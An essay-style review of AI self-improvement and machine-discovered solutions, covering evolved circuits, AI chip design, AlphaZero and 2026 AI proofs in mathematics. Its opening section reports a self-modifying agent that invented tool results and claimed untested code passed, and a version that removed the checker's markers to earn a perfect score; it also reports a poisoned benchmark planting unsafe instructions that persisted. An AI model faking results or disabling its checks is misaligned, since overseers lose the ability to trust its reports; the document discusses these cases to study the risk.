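A self-modifying program keeps changes that raise its score, so it can improve only as far as the score distinguishes better versions from worse ones. Chance is one obstacle, because an agent with a true success rate of 40 per cent will typically score about six percentage points too high or too low on 60 tasks. Reliably detecting a one-point improvement would require two versions to attempt about 20,000 tasks each, or somewhat fewer if both attempted the same ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

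Choosing the highest of many uncertain scores also favours versions that scored well by chance. The best Polyglot agent solved 38 per cent of the 50 tasks that the system used to compare versions, but only 30.7 per cent of the full set. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the 50 tasks were not simply easier. The improvement over the starting agent was nearly a third smaller on the full set.

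A program can also raise its score without doing what people want. In another experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop a model from faking tool use. The model sometimes made up a command and its result, including reports that its code had passed tests that were never run. The software added special markers to genuine tool records, so the researchers' checker counted a record as fake if a marker appeared in the model's own text.

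After two modifications, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect invented results. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. The agent had been told not to change the markers and could not see the checker's code. Another version partly solved the real problem but scored 1.67 out of 2, so selecting by score alone would have favored the version that cheated.

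One response is to let the tests improve along with the program, but if a program can change both its code and the standard for judging it, its scores may rise while its real ability does not. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping an independent reference that the program cannot alter. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used a corrupted benchmark to plant unsafe instructions in self-modifying agents. Later versions of the agents kept those instructions even after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark. These risks are a good reason to keep at least one protected level, even though the original argument treated protected levels as a handicap.

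The tests also limit what these experiments can show about different kinds of solutions. Every SWE-bench task comes from a fault that human programmers have already fixed, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can solve problems people cannot. The tests of paper decisions and mathematics grading score agents on agreement with people, so an agent that judged papers better than the conference reviewers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

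Some fixed tests do not have this limit. Sunehag proves that a single evaluator, chosen in advance, can set levels that require more and more work. A program that checks mathematical proofs is a practical example, because it can confirm a proof that no person could have found. A simulator can also measure a circuit that no engineer would have drawn. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for algorithms that a program can score even when they beat every known one.

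## Circuits and chips designed by machines

Circuits are a good place to look for different kinds of solutions, because engineers can measure whether a circuit works even if nobody can explain why. AIs also run on chips, so an AI that designed better ones would be improving its own hardware. However, one of the strangest circuits on record came from a program that had no intelligence.

### A tone detector that nobody designed

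Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a search modelled on natural selection to configure a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits software can rewire. The chip had a square grid of 4,096 cells, and he used 100 of them in one corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule or pass them on. Each cell's settings took 18 bits, so the whole circuit took 1,800, which allows about 10<sup>542</sup> possible settings.

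The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted in under five billionths of a second, while a single wave of the 1-kilohertz tone lasted at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

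The search worked as follows.

1. A program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The bigger the difference, the higher the score.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 from parents with good scores, usually by joining parts of two strings, and changed an average of 2.7 bits in each.
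4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

That makes 250,000 tests of about five seconds each, and the run took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts failed because they checked only whether the output counted as on or off, so small improvements did not raise the score.

| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives 5 volts whatever the input |
| 220 | Mostly copies the input to the output |
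| 1,100 | Holds a nearly steady 5 volts for the slow tone only |
| 1,400 | Loses that steady response, but is mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one |
| 2,800 | Has swapped the two responses, with brief glitches during the fast tone |
| 3,500 | Looks perfect, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No longer produces the spikes |

Thompson froze cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found that it needed only 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. Freezing one of them made it perform much worse, although no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

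The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range the chip had experienced during the search, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed it to 43°C and when open windows cooled it to 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. In this paper Thompson only predicted that the circuit would fail on other chips, because no two chips have exactly the same electrical properties, though retellings often report that it did fail. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, and he and his colleague Paul Layzell later used a similar approach to evolve a more robust circuit.

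Engineers avoid such designs by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and treating each part as a simple unit. Without these restrictions, a person working on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon. The search needed only a measurement of the output, so it could use physical effects that engineers suppress. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes another example, in which a search was supposed to produce an oscillator, but one circuit got its score by picking up radio signals from nearby computers.

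At first, nobody could fully explain the results. Davidson (2007), a repost of a 1997 magazine article, reports that Thompson did not know how a related circuit distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop". Thompson and Layzell later explained parts of the tone detector.

The circuit clearly differs in form from human designs, but producing it required neither intelligence nor self-improvement. The rules for choosing parents and changing bits stayed the same for all 5,000 generations, so the search never redesigned itself. A baffling design is therefore poor evidence that its designer was clever or had redesigned itself. It is also no evidence that the designer can find solutions people can't, since people obtained this circuit by building a simple search. Thompson thought that a human design for the same task would need much more silicon, but admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

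### The dispute over AlphaChip

Deciding where to put the parts of a chip is a much more commercial problem. One block of a modern processor can contain hundreds of memory units, called *macros*, and millions of small logic cells. Engineers want the wires between them to be short and not too crowded. Even 1,000 parts can be arranged on 1,000 squares in about 10<sup>2567</sup> ways.

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a reinforcement-learning method for laying out chips in *Nature*. Google later named the method AlphaChip. A neural network takes the parts and their connections as a graph and places the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then fits in the logic cells, and a formula scores the layout for wire length and crowding. Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to good scores. Engineers can train the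 network on older blocks first, so that it has already learned something about placement when it starts on a new one.

The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could need months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs AI models. In 2024 the company reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10, 15 and 25 blocks of three successive TPUs. The wires were on average 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 per cent shorter, respectively, than in the experts' layouts. AlphaChip also scattered the macros, which engineers tend to line up.

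Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip beat existing software. In 2023, a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California San Diego published results from rebuilding the method, partly with code that Google had released. Commercial software often did better than the rebuilt version, as did *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck. That year Kahng also retracted a favourable commentary he had written when the *Nature* paper came out. Igor Markov, a researcher at the chip-software company Synopsys, reached a similar conclusion and criticised the original paper for leaving out data and details that others needed to check it. Critics also objected that Google's code took starting positions for the cells from commercial software, which could have given it an advantage.

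Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not tested their method properly. They said the team had skipped the practice on older blocks, which was central to the method, and had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics chips. The team had also, they said, stopped training too early and tested older types of chip. They added that Google's method used the starting positions only to group cells together and did about as well without them. *Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and closed it in 2024, letting the paper stand with an addendum that gave more detail about the method.

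Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it valuable. It can't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternative software, because outsiders can't run that software on Google's confidential designs. But neither Google's account nor its critics' gives much support to the claim that machines find different kinds of solutions from human groups. Google says AlphaChip does in hours what takes experts months, with wires a few per cent shorter. The critics say a forty-year-old method based on random changes does at least as well.

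### How far AlphaEvolve closed a loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved parts of the system it runs on. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the highest-scoring ones become starting points for further changes. Google reported three results related to its own computing.

- **A circuit in the TPU.** AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices by removing bits that it did not need. Engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. Google gave no figure for the saving, and noted that its standard design software had independently found the same improvement at a later stage.
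- **Training code.** A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one routine 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the training time of Gemini by 1 per cent.
- **Data centres.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

Engineers could read all three changes. Google said it preferred the scheduling rule to a neural network partly because its staff could predict what the rule would do and fix it if it went wrong. None of the three resembles the tone detector, because AlphaEvolve was editing human-written code in languages that people had designed to be readable.

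The second result is a weak feedback loop, in which Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. By Amdahl's law, a 23 per cent speed-up that saves 1 per cent overall means that the routine took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. If each new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that a feedback cycle takes months. It did not measure whether a Gemini model that was faster to train found the next improvement more easily, which Sunehag's test of recursive gain would require.

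Such searches will probably become much more common. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment doesn't grow. At that rate, a search that costs a million dollars today would cost about a dollar in ten years.

### Processors designed by agents

By 2026, AI agents were designing whole processors. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their company's agent a 219-word brief for a small processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor accepts. Within twelve hours, the agent produced several complete layouts. The best could run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the 1.6 in the brief, and was about as fast as a low-end Intel processor from 2011.

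The brief specified a five-stage pipeline that handles instructions in order, and the agent chose details within that plan. For example, when a program jumps to another instruction, a pipelined processor wastes some work it has already begun. The agent built versions that lost two cycles this way and versions that lost one, and found that the one-cycle versions could still run fast enough. Krishna and colleagues point out that the original MIPS processor, a famous design from the 1980s, also lost only one cycle. The agent's fast multiplier likewise combined techniques that skilled designers already knew.

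Its mistakes were less like those of human designers. It sometimes treated code describing a circuit, where many things happen at once, like an ordinary program that runs line by line. It once concluded that fewer lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip, which does not follow. It eventually corrected such errors using reports from the design software. Krishna and colleagues still expect experienced architects to guide these systems.

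People also made the larger choices in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). A person suggested directions, such as running several instructions at once or out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design. When agents work from an existing design, they tend to stay close to it. *AIChipBench* (2026), a test of agents that design AI chips, includes twelve tasks that require a correct design. In a sample of the accepted designs, the typical speed on each task was 0.77 to 1.02 times that of the reference design. In a separate part of the test, agents tried to improve working designs. Successful attempts typically raised speed by 12 to 17 per cent, and each success took 25 to 43 hours of agent time, including failed attempts.

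#### Frostbite

According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the company's agents developed the Frostbite processor's instruction set, the compiler that translates programs into it, and everything else down to the final layout.

Frostbite uses *interaction nets*. An ordinary processor receives a list of instructions and has to work out which ones depend on others as it runs them. An interaction net represents the program as a graph and computes by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. No node can belong to two active pairs, so the processor can rewrite the pairs in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. One example program, which places five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another, takes 3,183 rewrites. The longest chain of rewrites in which each depends on the previous one is 262, so on average about 12 rewrites are ready at each step.

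In simulation, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core on 25 test programs. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes that people chose these programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that the advantage on the other 15 was 3.83 times. That is still large, so the agents had not merely fitted the design to the programs they tuned it on. However, the conventional core runs instructions in order, unlike the fastest processors, and some of the programs were 64 times smaller than in the usual benchmark.

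Frostbite is therefore very different from the processors people normally buy, but its central idea, interaction nets, came from the French computer scientist Yves Lafont, who introduced them in 1990. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) describes Tendrils, a four-person company in Cambridge that announced its own plan for an interaction-net processor eight days before Frostbite appeared. Architect Labs wrote that Frostbite had "zero architectural priors", meaning that nobody told the agents what kind of processor to build. But the agents began by reading research papers, and Architect Labs recommends an introduction to interaction nets that Tendrils wrote.

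The agents' own contribution was to choose this idea and make it work at every level, from compiler to layout. Some of the hardware features surprised the company's staff, who thought people would have found them difficult to devise. These features might show a small difference in form, but the staff could examine them and explain the principle behind the design. It is harder to argue for a difference in reach, because a small human team was already pursuing the same idea, although Tendrils had no benchmarks to compare with Frostbite's.

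### Chips that help to improve themselves

In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* reports that an AI model running on Redwood then found ways to improve the chip's timing and the code that runs on it. The model therefore helped redesign the hardware it ran on, but only to make it more efficient.

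Mirhoseini and Goldie, who led the work on AlphaChip, have founded Ricursive Intelligence to build such loops. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview* announces the release of a language model related to the one that powers the company's chip-design platform, and describes it as the beginning of a loop between models and hardware. The company has not yet published results for a chip. So far it has described how existing hardware influenced the model, since it chose a relatively simple model design partly because that would run efficiently on Nvidia's chips.

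That choice suggests how new chips could affect more than speed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. Neural networks did far better once researchers could run them on graphics chips, which multiply matrices quickly. A processor that made a neglected kind of computation efficient might likewise make a different kind of AI practical, and that AI might find different solutions. An AI able to redesign its chips and its own architecture together could explore combinations of the two more easily than companies that must design each around the other. None of the chips from 2026 has yet led to a new kind of AI.

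### Waiting for the factory

Each round of hardware redesign is slow because someone has to make the chips. Krishna and colleagues estimate that bringing an advanced chip to market usually takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. Sending a design to the factory (*tape-out*) can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a mistake is far more expensive than a software bug. Companies often spend more than half their budget on checking the design. After tape-out, the factory needs months to make the chips, and engineers must package and test them.

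OpenAI said in June 2026 that, with help from its own models, it had taken its first chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. They date the start of design work to mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. In their own benchmarks, published in August 2026, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that they had been able to test on several leading open models.

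In November, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in the finished chip. But people led the project, and the speed of the whole chip can't show how much the models contributed.

Faster design can shorten this cycle only so far, because each chip must still be manufactured and tested. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and six to manufacture and test. If an AI cut the design time to 12 hours, the cycle would fall from 30 months to just over six. Companies can start on the next chip before the last one is finished, so new chips may appear more often than that. But an AI that depends on a new chip can't help design the next one until that chip exists. This delay gives hardware the long generation time that growth models predict, whereas the agents that rewrote their own code went through 80 versions in two weeks.

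Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year over the past decade. An AI that improved itself would therefore probably get most of its early gains from software.

Designers can avoid waiting for a factory by testing on FPGAs. Thompson's 5,000 generations would have taken 2,500 years at six months each, but software could rewire his chip in a moment. Redwood also runs on an FPGA, and Architect Labs can usually turn a changed specification into a new working version within 48 hours. But FPGAs are slower and less efficient than chips made for one purpose. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz on its FPGA. The company projects that a manufactured version would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a comparable Nvidia device, but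 nobody has made one.

Simulation avoids building anything, though it can be slower than an FPGA. Its estimates can be accurate for conventional designs. *AIChipBench* found that estimated power use differed from measurements on a real board by at most 3.5 per cent. But a simulator includes only the physics its programmers put into it. An ordinary simulator of digital logic would have shown no effect from the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit, so a search that relied on it could never have found that circuit. Designers who use simulation to speed up a hardware loop may therefore exclude some of the strangest solutions.

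## Solutions found by AI in board games and mathematics

People can verify a win at chess or a formal proof without understanding how anyone thought of it, just as engineers can measure a circuit they don't understand. Games and mathematics also have a long record of human experts working on the same problems. Players have studied Go for more than two thousand years, and some mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 had been open for decades or longer.

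### How AlphaZero learned

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators but helped it win. AlphaGo had first learned from human games, and it estimated that a person would play that move about one time in 10,000. However, Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely, so people can also find moves that are very unlike past human play.

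AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned without human games. Its designers gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights, and it improved by repeatedly playing against itself and training on those games.

1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore about 800 continuations.
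3. The program plays a move that the search favours, for both sides in turn, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network can keep learning from it. For chess, training took nine hours and about 44 million games on thousands of Google's chips. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it won by choosing better positions to examine. In Bostrom's terms, this is a gain in quality. AlphaZero acquired it through practice, while its architecture, search procedure and training rule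 stayed as people had designed them.

AlphaZero's approach to chess was partly similar to that of humans. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe how it often gave up pieces for long-lasting pressure and pushed a pawn up the edge of the board towards the enemy king. But Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that its network had also learned to represent many concepts from human chess, such as the balance of material. It had no human examples to learn from, so it presumably arrived at these concepts because they are useful to anyone who plays the game.

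### Whether people can learn what they did not find

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and they treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. They looked for directions that consistently separated the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred from lines it had rejected.

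They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this student chose better moves in new positions of the same type. To test whether it was new, they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did.

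In the final test, four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. This is weak evidence on its own because so few people took part. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

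Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but are able to grasp. Their evidence that people can grasp it applies only to the concepts they tested, because they had already filtered out any that a weaker network could not learn. AlphaZero might have other concepts that no human player could learn from examples.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program compared each move with its own choice by estimating how each would change the player's chance of winning, which required simulating 58 billion game patterns. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and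 these moves became associated with better decisions.

Players who memorised the openings a program rated highest would score well on this measure without understanding them, because a program also graded the moves. The increase in new moves suggests that players did more than memorise, and Shin and colleagues think the programs may have encouraged them to abandon traditional strategies. Thousands of professionals had competed for decades without finding these improvements, then adopted many of them within a few years with the same brains. The programs' solutions differed in form from established human play, but people could evidently absorb at least some of them.

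Programs that play far better than people on average can still have blind spots that people do not share. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program learned to surround a group of KataGo's stones in a large loop, a threat that KataGo did not recognise until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

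### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, every input that makes the function equal zero has a real part of exactly ½.

These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. Each zero adds a wave to the error in an estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, and the wave's height grows roughly like *x*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *β* is the zero's real part. When *x* is 10<sup>100</sup>, raising *β* from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the wave about ten billion times as high.

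OpenAI first proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that some fixed number below 1 is an upper limit on the real parts of the zeros. According to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the company's preprint of 30 September gave a limit of 7/8. The proof connects old concepts, including techniques that the number theorists Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, although mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People could soon build on the proof. For a later version, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician supplied the idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the mathematician then improved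 it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof filled 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, and the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed it within a day.

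#### The key idea

The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov used elementary methods to prove a related statement about equations in finite number systems, which André Weil had first proved with much deeper methods. He found an upper limit on the number of solutions by constructing a function with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100, for example, has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

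Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude used *theta lifts* to get around this. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. In their proof, each lift imitates one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested that a sum over primes up to *x* would need a chain of about √*x* lifts. When *x* is a trillion, that is about a million lifts, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians.

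*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the rest of the proof into three steps.

1. The chains of lifts, together with other tools from modern number theory, give an upper limit for a combination of sums over primes. For arbitrarily large starting points *Y*, the combination stays below about √*x* for every *x* between *Y* and *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>.
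2. A zero with a real part above ½ would be incompatible with this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line at ½. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The first step contains nearly all the difficulty. The second and third use well-understood methods.

#### Old tools or new ideas

*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, tries to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics. It divides mathematics into 35 fields and compares five Lean proofs, two found with the help of AI and three found by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the highest share of links between steps that joined two different fields (29 per cent). The analysis was automatic and sorted steps partly by file name,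 so the exact numbers mean little.

According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof, though Alpöge considers one of the ideas behind it new. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, judges the proof still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. So far, the evidence fits the second possibility better.

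A proof that joins a dozen fields is the best candidate yet for a discovery that depends on one mind knowing more than a person can learn in a lifetime. But it doesn't show that such a mind was necessary, because a team of specialists might have covered the same fields if they had known to work together. Alpöge, who had prepared for the problem since he was a student, chose the setting in which Claude found the rest of the proof.

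Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Reviewers have reported several problems with the draft, according to *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. If the draft or a repaired version holds up, one person was capable of proving the hypothesis.

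### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Many planning problems, such as scheduling flights or blending fuels, amount to finding the best corner of a many-sided shape called a polytope. The simplex method, which people have used since the 1940s, finds it by moving along the edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that getting from one corner to any other on a shape with *d* dimensions and *n* flat sides never requires more than *n* − *d* edges. A cube has three dimensions and six sides, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

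*A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010), by Francisco Santos, describes the first known exception, a shape in 43 dimensions. Santos and two colleagues later found one in 20 dimensions, and DeepMind found one in 19 in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* notes that DeepMind used the same idea as the human team.

Santos's shapes broke the limit by only a few per cent, so researchers turned to a weaker version of the conjecture, which held that some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>*d*<sup>3</sup>, is always an upper limit on the number of steps. In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration called polymath3 to prove or disprove this, but it did neither. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the polynomial version is also false. Kalai (2026) adds in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*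 that on the same day the company settled the problem from polymath10, another of his online collaborations.

OpenAI's proof constructs shapes in which the number of steps outgrows every polynomial. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, calls the result remarkably strong. Her reason is that the paths stay too long even if each step can cross a whole face of the shape, provided the face has relatively few dimensions. She accepted the result because of its Lean certificate and had not examined the proof, so her praise is for the result, not the novelty of the method.

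She reports one AI-generated estimate that the smallest of these shapes has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions. Nobody could have found it by drawing or calculating examples. But its size isn't a sign of inhuman thinking, because mathematicians routinely reason about objects far too large to construct.

Of the 2026 cases, this one is the closest to a direct comparison with an organised human group, because of the polymath projects. Both projects fell far short of the yardstick of tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years. Researchers also had no strong prejudice about the answer to hold them back. According to Huiberts, some believed the polynomial conjecture, others doubted it, and most would not have bet either way. The failure of polymath3 therefore shows that the problem was hard for the groups that tried it, but not whether a much larger effort would have succeeded.

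### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, and every point on the plane of the equator stays on that plane. The axis and the plane are both *invariant subspaces* of the rotation. Hilbert spaces keep the ordinary notions of length and angle but can have infinitely many dimensions. Since about the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (a rule that moves points without tearing the space or stretching it beyond some limit) must also have an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space but larger than the single point at the centre.

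In the 1970s Per Enflo found an operator with no invariant subspace in a more general kind of space than a Hilbert space. His operator was a shift, which moves every term of a sequence one place along. An ordinary shift turns (*a*, *b*, *c*, …) into (0, *a*, *b*, …) and has an obvious invariant subspace, because sequences that begin with zero still begin with zero. Enflo avoided this by inventing an unusual definition of length to suit his operator. The definition of length in a Hilbert space is fixed, so his method does not work there. In 2023 Enflo argued in a preprint that no counterexample exists in a Hilbert space.

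On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An internal version of Claude found it, and the company's researchers checked it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the operator as a stack of small shifting blocks. The auditors also confirmed that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces in which people had already found counterexamples.

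Shifts are among the most familiar operators in the subject, and Enflo had built his counterexample from one. The paper seems to use a known operator in a new way, although experts have had only days to judge how new it is. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on the result, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research.

The short proof is five pages, which a person can hold in mind, so its length and number of parts do not explain why people had failed to find it. They had to find the right arrangement among a vast number of wrong ones, and perhaps to believe that it existed. A better searcher would have an advantage at this, but a human group could also have succeeded by happening to try the right construction. The Riemann proof differs because its length and breadth could have put it out of reach even for people who had the right idea.

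### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

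In the past, whoever proved a theorem could usually explain why it was true, but AI's Riemann proof came without such an explanation. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said of it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something should count as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it.

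Their definition excludes any mathematical solution that no human could ever understand. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't determine what an AI can find. The hypothesis is true whether or not anyone understands why, and people can safely use it in their own work.

Much of the difficulty in reading the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes from its length rather than from an alien way of thinking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would take about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge expects to be unnecessary. Human groups have also produced proofs that no one person could easily master. The classification of finite simple groups took several decades and fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers by about a hundred people.

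Mathematicians began to simplify the Riemann proof almost at once. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of several AI models and first posted it the day after the announcement. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves one essential estimate unproved.

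Both have therefore made the easier steps readable, but the hard estimate remains in the Lean files. If mathematicians can compress that too, the proof will turn out to be long but ordinary, like a badly organised version of one people could have written. If they still can't after many years, the case for a difference in form will be much stronger. Tao has argued for more of this work, which he calls "proof digestion". He thinks the most valuable part is finding a theorem's right proof, which may be quite different from its first.

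Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. If the comparison is right, people will learn from AI proofs as Go players learned from AI moves. But while a Go player can win more games by copying a good move without knowing why it works, someone who uses a theorem without understanding its proof will find it much harder to prove the next one.

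### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss Lerchner's *abstraction barrier* hypothesis, that AI systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form concepts beyond them. This is plausible because people sort the world into objects, causes and categories before they write about it, so a system that learns from text never encounters it unsorted. The system might combine these categories faster and more widely than any person could, yet never find that a different set would work better. In Boden's terms, its creativity could be combinational and exploratory but not transformative.

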